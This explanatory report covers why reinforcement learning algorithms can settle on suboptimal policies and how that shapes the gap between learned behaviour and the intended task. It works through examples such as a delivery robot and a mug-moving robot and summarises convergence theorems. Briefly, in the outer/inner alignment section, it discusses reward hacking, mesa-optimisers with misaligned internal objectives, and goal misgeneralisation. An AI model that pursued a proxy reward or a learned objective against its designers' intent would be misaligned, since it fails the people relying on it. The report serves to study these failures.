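# Why reinforcement learning can miss the best policy, and what this does to the gap between learned behaviour and the intended task

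## From the intended task to the learned policy: where the gap arises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Researchers use this method to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chatbots. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network.

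A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for a policy that earns high reward, and the reward is at best a good description of the task the designers want done. The learned policy can therefore differ from what they intended for two reasons. The reward may describe the task badly, or the search may end at a policy that earns less reward than the best one, since most practical algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best. Falling short of the best policy hurts performance on the intended task when the reward is accurate, but sometimes helps when the reward is wrong.

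### A robot at a junction

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build it from six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. One run through the process yields rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return of the run is

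r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

so a reward counts for less the later it comes. The expected return of a policy, written J, is the average return over the runs that the policy produces. A globally optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy exceeds. With finitely many states and actions, at least one always exists.

For example, a hospital delivery robot might start each episode at a junction. If it turns left, it drops its parcel on a nearby shelf, collects a reward of 4, and the episode ends. If it turns right, it collects nothing yet and reaches a door. There it can push through to the ward for a reward of 10 or turn back for nothing, and the episode ends either way. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always turning left has a return of 4, while turning right and pushing through has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and is globally optimal. Turning left becomes optimal when γ falls below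 0.4. At γ = 0.3, for instance, going to the ward has a return of only 3.

Skalse and Abate call a policy "optimal" only if it takes only the best actions in every state, including states it never visits. This is slightly stricter than requiring the highest possible expected return. At γ = 0.3, a robot that always turns left has the highest possible expected return even if its policy would wrongly turn back at the door, because it never reaches the door unless somebody puts it there.

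Now go back to γ = 0.9 and let training begin badly. Write p for the probability that the robot turns right at the junction and q for the probability that it pushes through the door. Its expected return is

J = 4(1 − p) + 9pq.

Suppose p and q are both zero, so that J = 4. Raising p a little lowers J, because the robot gives up a sure 4 to reach a door and turn back. Raising q a little changes nothing, because the robot never reaches the door. Raising both a little still lowers J, because the loss of 4p outweighs the gain of 9pq until q passes 4/9. The policy is therefore a local optimum: no small change improves it, although a distant policy has an expected return of 9. Its regret, the best achievable expected return minus its own, is 9 − 4 = 5.

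Many algorithms, including the large family of policy gradient methods, can get stuck at such a point because they move in small steps. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected return fastest. *Policy Gradient with Tree Search* (2025) notes that these updates can end in suboptimal local maxima unless every state keeps some weight in them, a condition that is hard to meet in large problems. It would be easy to meet for the delivery robot. Starting a few episodes at the door would let the robot learn to push through, and turning right would soon raise its expected return.

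However, a learner can visit every state and still miss the best policy. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) gives an example with two cooperating agents, each of which chooses between actions *a* and *b* with its own separate policy. Both choosing *a* is strictly better than both choosing *b*. Yet if the policy gradient starts close enough to the point where both always choose *b*, it converges to that point, even though the system keeps returning to all its states. Near that point, neither agent gains by shifting towards *a* on its own. The conditions that rule out such traps need a separate section.

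### What the designers wanted and what they wrote down

So far, this report has treated the reward as if it captured the task. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes three levels of specification. The ideal specification is a hypothetical full description of what the designer wants, the design specification is the proxy the designer builds into the system, and the revealed specification is what the system does in the world. In one example, a robot should move a mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. The proxy might encourage the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalise it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place, but not for breaking the mug.

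In reinforcement learning, the ideal specification is the intended task. A utility U can represent this task by measuring how good a policy's behaviour is by the designers' standards, though U may never be available during training. The design specification is the specified reward R. The revealed specification is the learned policy's behaviour.

Rudner and Toner treat the mismatch mostly as a problem of finding a good proxy. But they also list a different kind of difficulty: machine learning systems have trouble learning to achieve even simple objectives that take time or several decisions in a row. This difficulty can remain even when the reward is good, as it is for the delivery robot at its shelf, so a better proxy would not necessarily help.

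### The reward-result gap

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) named the second problem. They proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training a policy on it by reinforcement learning, which they describe as separating the "What?" (what to achieve) from the "How?" (how to achieve it).

Leike and colleagues give a short existence proof for the "What?". If any histories of behaviour would satisfy the user, then some reward function exists whose optimal policies produce only such histories. One example is a function that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history is one of them. So in principle, a good enough reward function removes all the problems that come from bad incentives. But the proof covers only optimal policies. They add that in practice it also matters whether a model can represent and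 learn that reward function, and whether the trained agent behaves closely enough to the way it favours.

The reward-result gap concerns that last condition. They define it as the difference between the reward model and the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's policy. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from an agent's behaviour the reward it appears to pursue, so the gap is between that reward and the one the agent received. Their central claim is that an agent with a correctly aligned reward may still behave in an unaligned way, because it may fail to converge to an optimal policy.

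The delivery robot is a small example. Its designers specified the right rewards, 4 for the shelf and 10 for the ward, but after training it went to the shelf. An observer who knows that γ = 0.9 and assumes the robot acts optimally must conclude that the shelf's reward is at least nine-tenths of the ward's, when it is actually four-tenths.

The definition depends heavily on the word "perfect". Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, had already identified the main obstacle, which is that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify a unique reward, although observing the same agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, rules out some candidates.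 Inference also requires an assumption about how behaviour relates to reward, and Skalse and Abate find that even mild errors about the discount rate can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The robot's trips to the shelf, for example, would also be optimal under the true rewards with a γ below 0.4, so an observer watching it at the junction cannot tell whether it is poorly trained or optimal for a low γ. The definition is therefore more useful for identifying a problem than for measuring it.

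Leike and colleagues list more concrete causes. Rewards may be too sparse, poorly shaped, or of the wrong order of magnitude. A reward with these faults may still rank every policy correctly. For example, multiplying all the robot's rewards by a thousand does not change which policy is best, but it can disrupt the training of a neural network. Training may also stall early because of badly chosen settings, or the agent may explore too little. Leike and colleagues point out that even agents that are provably optimal in a Bayesian sense, meaning that they act as well as their prior beliefs allow, can miss the optimal policy for lack of exploration. The list also includes unintended behaviour during learning and problems of robustness, where the agent meets a changed distribution of states or inputs crafted by an adversary. Robustness problems can affect a policy that was optimal in training.

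They conclude that if the learner has known shortcomings, the best reward to give it may differ from a pure statement of what the user wants. A bonus of 5 for reaching the door does not reflect what a delivery is worth, but it would get the junction robot out of its trap.

### Splitting the gap in two

For most purposes the designers care less about which reward a policy appears to pursue than about how much worse it does the task than it could have. Call this the gap to the task: the best achievable U minus the U of the learned policy. Let π_U be the policy that is best for the task, π_R the policy that is best for the specified reward, and π_L the policy that training actually delivers. Adding and subtracting U(π_R) gives

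U(π_U) − U(π_L) = [U(π_U) − U(π_R)] + [U(π_R) − U(π_L)].

The first bracket is the loss in U that would remain even if the reward were optimised perfectly. It is never negative, because by definition no policy has a higher U than π_U. The second bracket is the effect on the task of missing the reward's optimum. It can have either sign, because the reward-optimal policy may do the task better or worse than the learned one. If R and U are the same function, π_R is also best for the task, so the first bracket is zero and the second is the regret, meaning the best achievable return minus the learned policy's return.

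In a worked example, the mug robot's reward starts at 10, with 2 deducted for being slow and 3 for putting the mug in the wrong place. The designers value an intact mug in the right place at 10, an intact mug in the wrong place at 6, a cracked mug in the right place at 2 and a cracked mug in the wrong place at 1. The robot can follow one of four policies. Policy A is slow and leaves the mug intact in the right place. Policy B is fast and puts the mug in the right place but cracks it. Policy C is slow and leaves the mug intact in the wrong place. Policy D is fast, cracks the mug and puts it in the wrong place. Policy A is best for the intended task, but policy B earns the highest reward.

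| Learned policy | U | R | Regret under R | Cost of the reward | Effect of missing its optimum | Gap to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 5 | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 7 | 3 | 8 | +1 | 9 |

If training produces C, the gap is 8 − 4 = 4. If it produces D, the gap is 8 + 1 = 9. D has the lower regret, so anyone judging the two runs by reward would call it the better result, even though it is the worst of the four policies at the task. Missing the optimum narrowed the gap in one run and widened it in the other, and the size of the regret did not indicate which would happen. Since the gap cannot fall below zero, the second term can at most cancel the first, as it does when training produces A.

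Now suppose the designers repair the reward so that R = U. Policy A is then best under both. If training still delivers C, the gap is again 4, but it now splits as 0 + 4, all of it regret. The robot behaves as before, making a slow trip and leaving the mug unbroken in the wrong place. However, more or better optimisation now leads from C to A and closes the gap, whereas under the original reward it leads from C to B, perhaps by way of D, and doubles the gap.

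A disappointing policy is therefore poor evidence about its own cause. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) make this point about the common practice of testing a learned reward by training a policy on it and seeing how the policy does. This test cannot distinguish a reward that fails to reflect what users want from an optimiser that fails to optimise the reward. They propose a distance that compares two reward functions directly, without training a policy, so the optimiser cannot affect the result. The distance applies only to the first term, and it needs a reference reward to compare with.

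The first term can be large even when the second is zero. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a small example where the learner fits a reward to comparisons, and the fitted reward equals the optimal value function up to a constant. A value function measures what a state leads to, so the fitted reward treats states that lead to good outcomes as though they were good in themselves. With the example's two parameters at ε = 0.1 and M = 10, the best policy earns a true average reward of 0.75. Every policy that maximises the fitted reward earns −1, so the gap is 1.75 even though optimisation has fully succeeded.

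The split depends on two choices. The first is which policy serves as π_R when several tie for the highest reward. This choice changes how the gap is divided but not its total. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy ties and the division is arbitrary. The second choice is the set of policies over which the two maxima are taken. If that set contains only policies the network can represent, and the network cannot represent policy A, then neither term includes the loss from lacking A.

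Leike and colleagues wrote that an agent with higher performance is more likely to produce surprising unintended behaviour, but may also be more aligned because it is better at avoiding unsafe states. By unintended behaviour they meant something like reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high specified reward by behaviour that fails the task. Which effect dominates depends on the reward and the stage of training, and cannot be determined from the identity alone.

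### Outer and inner alignment

A similar pair of terms, outer and inner alignment, appears in the AI safety literature. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) considers trained networks that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they internally search through possible plans or outputs for ones that score high on an objective represented inside them. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective the mesa-objective. The base objective is what the training process selects for, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend, and inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

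The first term of the identity corresponds fairly well to outer alignment, since both concern the distance between R and U, apart from any effect of training. The second term corresponds much less well to inner alignment, mainly because every policy has a second term, while the inner problem exists only for learned optimisers. The delivery robot could run on a table of two probabilities, with no search or internal objective, and it would still lose 5 by going to the shelf. Conversely, a mesa-optimiser might have exactly the right objective but plan badly, and its second term would then be positive despite correct inner alignment.

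The two schemes also differ in that outer and inner alignment compare objectives, while the identity compares results. A difference in objectives may not affect results for a long time. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things both earn full reward in training, so if the designers do want doors, both terms are zero for either agent. In mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent that seeks red things competently pursues the wrong goal, a failure that later work calls goal misgeneralisation. Its second term is positive in the new mazes but still zero in the old ones, so the gap has to be stated for a particular environment.

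Hubinger and colleagues present the problem of misaligned mesa-optimisers as one kind of reward-result gap. They describe the gap, which is Leike's term, as the difference between what an algorithm does and what its programmers want. This is broader than the original definition, which starts from the reward model and so excludes errors in the reward itself. Policy B cracks the mug but earns all the available reward, so it would have a reward-result gap under the broader description but need not have one under the original definition.

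Later usage is looser still. *AI Deception* (2025) keeps close to the original sense of outer alignment, the challenge of specifying a reward that faithfully reflects human values and intentions. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) applies both terms to training classifiers. It treats the model as if it were an optimiser, but expressly does not claim that the model is a mesa-optimiser. The delivery robot stuck at its shelf could count as a case of inner misalignment only under a similar "as if" reading.

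## Conditions under which the best policy is found

Three standard theorems give conditions under which value iteration, tabular Q-learning and softmax policy gradient find the best policy for the specified reward. The theorems concern only the return, so they do not establish whether the reward describes the intended task or whether an agent that reaches the optimum has reward as its goal.

### Value iteration

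Value iteration needs the transition probabilities and rewards in advance, so it is a planning method more than a learning method. It keeps a table with one number V(s) per state, an estimate of the best return available from there. Each sweep through the table replaces every entry with the score of the best action:

V(s) ← max over a of [r(s,a) + γ · (average of V over the next states)].

In the delivery robot example, γ is 0.9 and all values in the table start at zero. The first sweep gives the door a value of 10 and the junction a value of 4, because the door's value was still 0 when the sweep began. In the second sweep, 0.9 × 10 is greater than 4, so the junction's value rises to 9. Further sweeps change nothing. The policy does not get stuck on choosing the shelf here, because each sweep updates the door's value even if the current policy would never go there.

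The method works in general because each sweep shrinks the errors. Suppose no entry is off by more than e. The rewards are exact, so an action's score can be wrong only through the entries for the next states, which the update multiplies by γ. Each score, including the highest, is therefore off by at most γe. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (Liu, Li and Wei, 2024) states this property as the update being a γ-contraction in the largest error. The table of true optimal values is therefore the only one the update leaves unchanged, and the sweeps approach it from any starting point. Cutting the largest error a hundredfold takes at most 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

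### Tabular Q-learning

Q-learning does without the known model. Its table has an entry Q(s,a) for each action in each state, an estimate of the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. When the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in s′, it moves that one entry part of the way towards a new target:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s,a) + α · [r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)].

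Here α is the step size. The average target is what a sweep of value iteration would compute, so the shrinking by γ still applies, but individual targets are noisy.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the convergence theorem for finite problems requires that rewards are bounded, that the learner visits every state-action pair infinitely often, and that the step sizes for each pair sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. The learner's table of values then converges to the true optimal values with probability one, and choosing the action with the highest value in each state gives an optimal policy.

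The step sizes must have an infinite sum, because otherwise an estimate that starts far from the true value might never reach it. The sum of their squares must be finite, or the noise might never average out. Steps of 1/n, where n is the number of visits to a state-action pair, satisfy both conditions. Steps of 1/n² fail the first, and a constant step fails the second.

The step-size condition already implies the visiting condition because, as *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out, the steps taken at a pair can have an infinite total only if the learner keeps returning to it. A common way to keep the learner returning is ε-greedy exploration, where it usually takes the action that looks best but picks at random with a small probability ε. This is not always enough. In the setting of *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026), episodes restart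 only when the learner reaches a terminal state, so a learner that entered a region with no exit would never return to the rest of the problem. The paper has to assume that no such region exists.

The delivery robot has no such region, and it escapes its trap with Q-learning. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the first estimates favour the shelf at the junction and turning back at the door. The robot then turns right in one episode in 20 and pushes through on one door visit in 20, so it first reaches the ward after about 400 episodes on average. With steps of 1/n, its estimate for pushing through immediately rises to 10. Its estimate for turning right is an average that still includes about 20 worthless visits, so the robot needs about 17 more visits, or about 340 more episodes, before that estimate passes 4 and it prefers the ward.

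Step sizes that guarantee convergence can still make learning slow. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tests several on a two-state example with temporal-difference learning, a close relative of Q-learning that estimates the value of a fixed policy. After 20,000 steps, the 1/n schedule, which meets the conditions for convergence, has an error of 1.71, ten times that of a constant step size that violates them. The error is still large because the total movement under 1/n grows only like the logarithm of n. *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance* (2020) finds that Q-learning with 1/n steps also converges much more slowly than the best achievable rate when γ is close to 1, as it is in many applications.

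### Softmax policy gradient

In the tabular softmax version of policy gradient, the policy has a separate adjustable number θ(s,a), called a logit, for each action in each state. The probability of an action is

π(a|s) = exp θ(s,a) / (sum of exp θ(s,b) over all actions b),

and each update adds the gradient of expected return, multiplied by a learning rate η, to the logits.

*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) describes the usual view in textbooks and surveys that policy gradient methods converge only to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. There were almost no results on how good such a point would be. The obstacle is that expected return is not a concave function of the logits. Any stationary point of a concave function is a global maximum, but other functions can also have stationary points partway up a slope or at lower peaks.

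A function that is not concave can still have no suboptimal local maxima. For example, with two actions whose rewards are 1 and 0, the expected return is an S-shaped function of the better action's logit minus the other's. The lower half of the curve bends upwards, so the function is not concave, but it rises everywhere, so gradient ascent always moves towards the better action.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that in the general tabular case, too, the return from every state approaches the best possible as the number of updates goes to infinity. They assume exact gradients, a separate logit for every state and action, a start distribution μ that gives every state a positive probability, rewards between 0 and 1, and a learning rate of at most (1−γ)³/8. Liu and colleagues later extended the result to any constant learning rate.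 Without separate logits, convergence to the best policy can fail. Bhandari and Russo give a two-state problem in which sharing a single parameter between the states creates a bad local optimum, even though the best policy is available.

The reason lies in the form of the gradient. For the logit of action a in state s, it is

d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s,a) / (1−γ).

The factor d(s) is the share of time the current policy spends in state s, with later steps discounted and episodes starting from μ. The factor π(a|s) is the current probability of taking action a in state s. The advantage A(s,a) is the return from taking a once in s and then following the policy, minus the return from following it throughout. Dividing by 1−γ converts shares of time into a discounted number of steps.

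If a policy is not optimal, some action in some state has a positive advantage. A start distribution that covers every state makes d(s) positive everywhere, and a softmax policy with finite logits gives every action a positive probability. The gradient for the action with positive advantage is proportional to the product of these three factors, so it is also positive. A suboptimal policy with finite logits therefore cannot be a stationary point.

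The formula also shows how much the delivery robot benefits from starting some episodes at the door. Suppose its probabilities of turning right, p, and of pushing through, q, are both 0.01 at first. If every episode starts at the junction, the gradient for pushing through is 9pq(1−q), or about 0.0009. If half the episodes start at the door, it is about 0.05. For very small learning rates, one can solve for the whole path of p and q. If every episode starts at the junction, p falls to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ before q is high enough to make turning right worthwhile, but if half start at the door, p falls only to about 0.007.

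Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that the theorem's conclusion can fail without full coverage, when training never starts in some state and no other state leads there. They leave open whether full coverage is needed in problems whose states are better connected.

### Three arms

The gradient is never exactly zero at a suboptimal policy, but it could approach zero as the probability of a good action shrinks. Ruling this out is the hard part of the proof by Agarwal and colleagues. They show that the return from each state never falls during training and so approaches a limit. If an action stayed better than that limit, its probability would have to go to zero, and they show that the logit changes this would require lead to a contradiction.

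A multi-armed bandit, for example, has a single state, and each action, called an arm, gives its reward and ends the episode. The logit gradient reduces to π(a) · (r(a) − J), where J is the expected reward. Suppose the best arm gives a reward of 1, a good arm gives 0.9 and a bad arm gives 0, and the policy already chooses the good arm almost every time, so that J = 0.8992.

| Arm | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Logit gradient |
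|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1008 | 0.0001008 |
| Good | 0.9 | 0.998 | 0.0008 | 0.0007984 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.001 | −0.8992 | −0.0008992 |

The best arm has 126 times the good arm's advantage but about a thousandth of its probability, so the good arm's logit rises almost eight times as fast. One update with η = 0.4 lowers the best arm's probability from 0.001 to 0.0009997. Expected reward still rises, because the bad arm's probability falls more.

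J cannot stay below 0.9 forever. It is above 0.9 exactly when the best arm is more than nine times as likely as the bad one. While J is below 0.9, the best arm's logit rises and the bad arm's falls, so the ratio between their probabilities keeps growing. The ratio cannot level off below nine, because all three logits would then settle at finite values where the best arm still has a positive gradient. Once J passes 0.9, the good arm has a negative advantage and only the best arm's logit rises. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) uses a similar argument, for any number of arms, for a method that trains a policy on its own reward-weighted samples, in the limit of infinitely many samples.

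The turnaround is slow, though. Treating the updates as a continuous flow gives a good estimate of the timing at η = 0.4. The best arm's probability falls for about 12,000 updates, to roughly 0.00055. Expected reward takes about 24,000 updates to rise from 0.8992 to 0.9, and the best arm reaches a probability of one half after about 50,000. If both rare arms start with a tenth of the probability, these times are about ten times as long.

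Mei and colleagues ran a similar bandit with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy took more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best arm.

### How long the limit can take

The theorem of Agarwal and colleagues gives no convergence rate, and they conjectured that convergence could be exponentially slow in quantities such as the number of states. Mei and colleagues proved that in a bandit with η = 0.4, the regret after t updates is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best arm has had so far. They also proved that regret eventually shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/t, so only the constant in the bound can be improved.

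The constant can be very large. If K arms start out equally likely, c is at least 1/K, which gives a reasonable bound of 5K²/t. In the bandit above, c is about 0.00055, so the bound guarantees a regret below 0.05 only after about 330 million updates. Regret actually falls below 0.05 after about 50,000. The bound is therefore very pessimistic here, but the delay does come from the best arm's lowest probability, as the bound implies.

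With many states, the delays can compound. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a problem with at most three actions per state and gave the algorithm every apparent advantage: exact gradients, a uniform starting policy and a uniform start distribution. For γ above 0.96, a large enough set of states S and a small enough learning rate, bringing the average regret down to 0.07 still takes at least

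(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

updates, where |S| is the number of states and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

Their problem contains a chain of key states. In each, one action collects a reward of about 0.5 immediately, while the best action leads further along the chain to a return close to 1, provided the policy also chooses well in the later states. At first it does not, so the best action looks worse than the quick reward and loses probability. By the time the later choices have improved, the best action has become so rare that its gradient is tiny. The policy learns the next key state only after this one, and the best action there loses probability in the meantime. Li and colleagues show that the learning time of each key state grows at least roughly as the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places before it. If one state took a million updates, the state two places later would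 take about a billion and the state four places later about 3 × 10¹³.

This is a deliberately constructed worst case. Li and colleagues do not give values for c₁ and c₂, so the formula cannot predict the training time of any particular problem. It does show that a method guaranteed to reach the optimum eventually can take longer to do so than any training budget allows.

Other update rules can avoid much of the delay. The natural policy gradient rescales the update so that the factor π(a|s) cancels and each logit changes in proportion to its action's advantage. In the three-armed bandit, at the same η = 0.4, the best arm overtakes the good one after 173 updates. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this method comes within ε of the best return after at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the number of states. But the method needs accurate advantages even for actions the policy almost never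 takes.

Another remedy is to add a bonus for entropy, which keeps the policy from becoming too close to deterministic. Mei and colleagues prove that the policy then converges exponentially fast, but to the one that maximizes reward plus the bonus rather than reward alone. With a bonus weight of 0.1, the policy in the three-armed bandit converges to taking the best arm 73% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.973.

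### What deep reinforcement learning supplies

In a bandit, softmax policy gradient can find the best arm without exact gradients. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that updates from sampled rewards converge to the best arm with probability one at any constant learning rate. Convergence can still be slow. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves a 1/t rate for a learning rate that would be about 0.00005 in the three-armed example, and notes that the sampled method has the same plateaus and sensitivity to the starting policy as the exact-gradient method. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) bounds the total reward lost during training, but only for learning rates that shrink with the square of the gap between the best and second-best arms, a requirement he calls "disappointing".

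With many states, sampling can also cut exploration short, and the usual guarantee is weaker. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, which estimates its gradient from episodes that the current policy generates. The estimates are right on average but often vary widely. With suitably decreasing step sizes, the algorithm is guaranteed to reach a local optimum, which may not be the best policy.

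| Condition | Which guarantee needs it | What deep reinforcement learning usually supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Known transition probabilities and rewards | Value iteration | Sampled transitions |
| A separate table entry or logit for each state, or for each state and action | All three | A network whose weights all states share |
| Endless visits to every state-action pair | Q-learning | A finite run that may never reach most states |
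| Step sizes with an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares | Q-learning | A constant step, or a schedule that ends with the run |
| Exact gradients | Softmax policy gradient | Noisy estimates from batches of episodes |
| A start distribution that covers every state | Softmax policy gradient | The task's own starting states, often only a few |
| Unlimited updates | Q-learning and softmax policy gradient | A fixed training budget |

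## Restricted policy classes and approximate values

A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so an update that improves the policy in one state also changes it in others. A policy class is restricted when its action probabilities cannot be set independently in each state, and the guarantee for softmax policy gradient does not cover such classes.

Restriction can cost return in two ways. The class may contain no good policy, or it may contain one that the algorithm misses. Write J* for the highest expected return of any policy, J_C for the highest within the class, and J_L for the expected return of the learned policy. Then

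J* − J_L = [J* − J_C] + [J_C − J_L].

Only a larger policy class, such as a bigger network, can shrink the first bracket. The second bracket is the regret within the class, which a better algorithm could remove without changing the class. If the reward describes the task correctly, both add to the gap between learned behaviour and the intended task.

### One probability for two states

*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) uses Bhandari and Russo's two-state problem to show a case where the first bracket is zero and the second is large. The system is in a left or a right state, and the action, "left" or "right", determines its next state. Staying left costs 1 per step, staying right costs nothing, and switching costs 2. The system starts on the left with probability 0.6 and otherwise on the right, and the aim is to minimise the expected discounted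 cost with γ = 0.8. The policy has a single parameter θ, the probability of choosing "right" in either state.

Always choosing left has a cost of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 from the left state and 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 from the right state, for an average of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4. Always choosing right has a cost of 2 from the left state and 0 from the right state, for an average of 1.2. No policy does better than always choosing right, even one with a separate parameter for each state, so the class contains the global optimum.

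For values of θ in between, the next state is the right one with probability θ wherever the system is now. The first step has an expected cost of 1.4 − 0.2θ, and every later step has an expected cost of 1 + 2θ − 3θ². The later steps together have a discounted weight of 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4, so

J(θ) = 1.4 − 0.2θ + 4(1 + 2θ − 3θ²) = 5.4 + 7.8θ − 12θ².

This cost rises from 5.4 at θ = 0 to about 6.67 at θ = 0.325, then falls to 1.2 at θ = 1. Gradient descent from any θ below 0.325 ends at the always-left policy (θ = 0), whose cost is 4.5 times that of the best policy.

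The policy gradient theorem gives the same slope at θ = 0, state by state. Under always-left, the system spends 4.6 discounted steps in the left state and 0.4 in the right one. Choosing right once from the left state costs 2 to get there and 0.8 × 6 afterwards, or 6.8 in total, compared with 5 for staying. Choosing right once from the right state costs 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, compared with 6. The slope is therefore

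4.6 × (6.8 − 5) + 0.4 × (4.8 − 6) = 7.8.

The right state favours choosing right, but the left state has more than eleven times its weight. This would not matter if each state had its own parameter. The policy would first learn to stay in the right state, and once it stayed there with a probability above 0.75, switching from the left state would also increase the return. Because the states share a parameter, the policy cannot learn to stay in the right state first.

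### One changed action at a time

DeWeese and Qu call the gradient myopic. The policy draws each action independently, so a run of steps that includes m choices of "right" has a probability of at most θᵐ. Runs with two or more such choices contribute only terms in θ² and above, which vanish from the derivative at θ = 0. The gradient there reflects only the difference between always going left and going right once then coming straight back, which incurs the switching cost twice and hardly uses the free state. A small increase in θ does raise the cost, so the gradient is correct, but it carries no information about what would happen if the policy kept going right.

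The proposed remedy is to treat θ as the probability of drawing the whole policy "always right" instead of "always left". The learner follows the drawn policy for k steps and then draws again, so the gradient reflects the effect of changing k actions in a row. With k = 1 this is the ordinary policy gradient.

| k | Cost of trying right from the left state (staying left: 5) | Cost of trying right from the right state (going left: 6) | Slope at θ = 0 |
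|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.80 | 4.80 | 7.80 |
| 2 | 5.84 | 3.84 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 5.07 | 3.07 | −1.05 |
| 4 | 4.46 | 2.46 | −2.12 |

At k = 3, trying right from the left state still has a slightly higher cost than staying, but the reduction in cost in the right state now outweighs this increase. The cost then keeps falling as θ goes from 0 to 1, so descent reaches the best policy from any starting θ.

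In general, DeWeese and Qu prove that wherever the k-step method can come to rest, its expected cost exceeds that of the best deterministic policy in the class by at most

8γᵏ · g_max / (1 − γ),

where g_max is the largest possible cost of one step. Before it comes to rest there is an additional error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T updates, provided the k-step cost is a smooth function of the policy. The bound falls exponentially in k but starts high. In the two-state problem it equals 80 × 0.8ᵏ, and always-left is only 4.2 worse than always-right, so the bound does not rule out always-left until k = 14.

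The guarantee also makes the demanding assumption that the learner can put any probability on any deterministic policy in the class. In the two-state problem, this takes one number. A network that controls a robot can express far too many deterministic policies to store a probability for each. DeWeese and Qu suggest that diffusion models might represent such a distribution, but they leave this to future work, along with problems where the learner does not know the costs and transitions in advance. Longer commitments also increase the computation needed for each gradient.

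Another limit is that the comparison is with deterministic policies, and even the best of these in the class can be poor when the agent cannot tell some situations apart. For example, a robot may have to turn left to leave one room and right to leave another that looks the same to it. If it always turns the same way, it will stay in one of the rooms forever, whereas choosing at random each time will eventually get it out of both.

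### Two agents with one reward

Cooperating agents with separate policies also form a restricted class, because each draws its action without knowing what the other has drawn. In the two-agent example mentioned earlier, from *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, the pair earns 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. If the agents choose *a* with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is

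J = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq.

The slope of the expected reward in p is 3q − 1, so the first agent gains from choosing *a* more often only if the second already chooses it more than a third of the time. Gradient ascent with small steps leads both agents to choose *b* from any start where p + q is below 2/3, which gives a reward of 1 instead of 2.

A single controller that chooses for both agents does not have this problem, because it can shift probability directly from the pair (*b*, *b*) to the pair (*a*, *a*). Its expected reward is twice the probability of (*a*, *a*) plus the probability of (*b*, *b*), which is linear in these probabilities and so has no inferior peaks.

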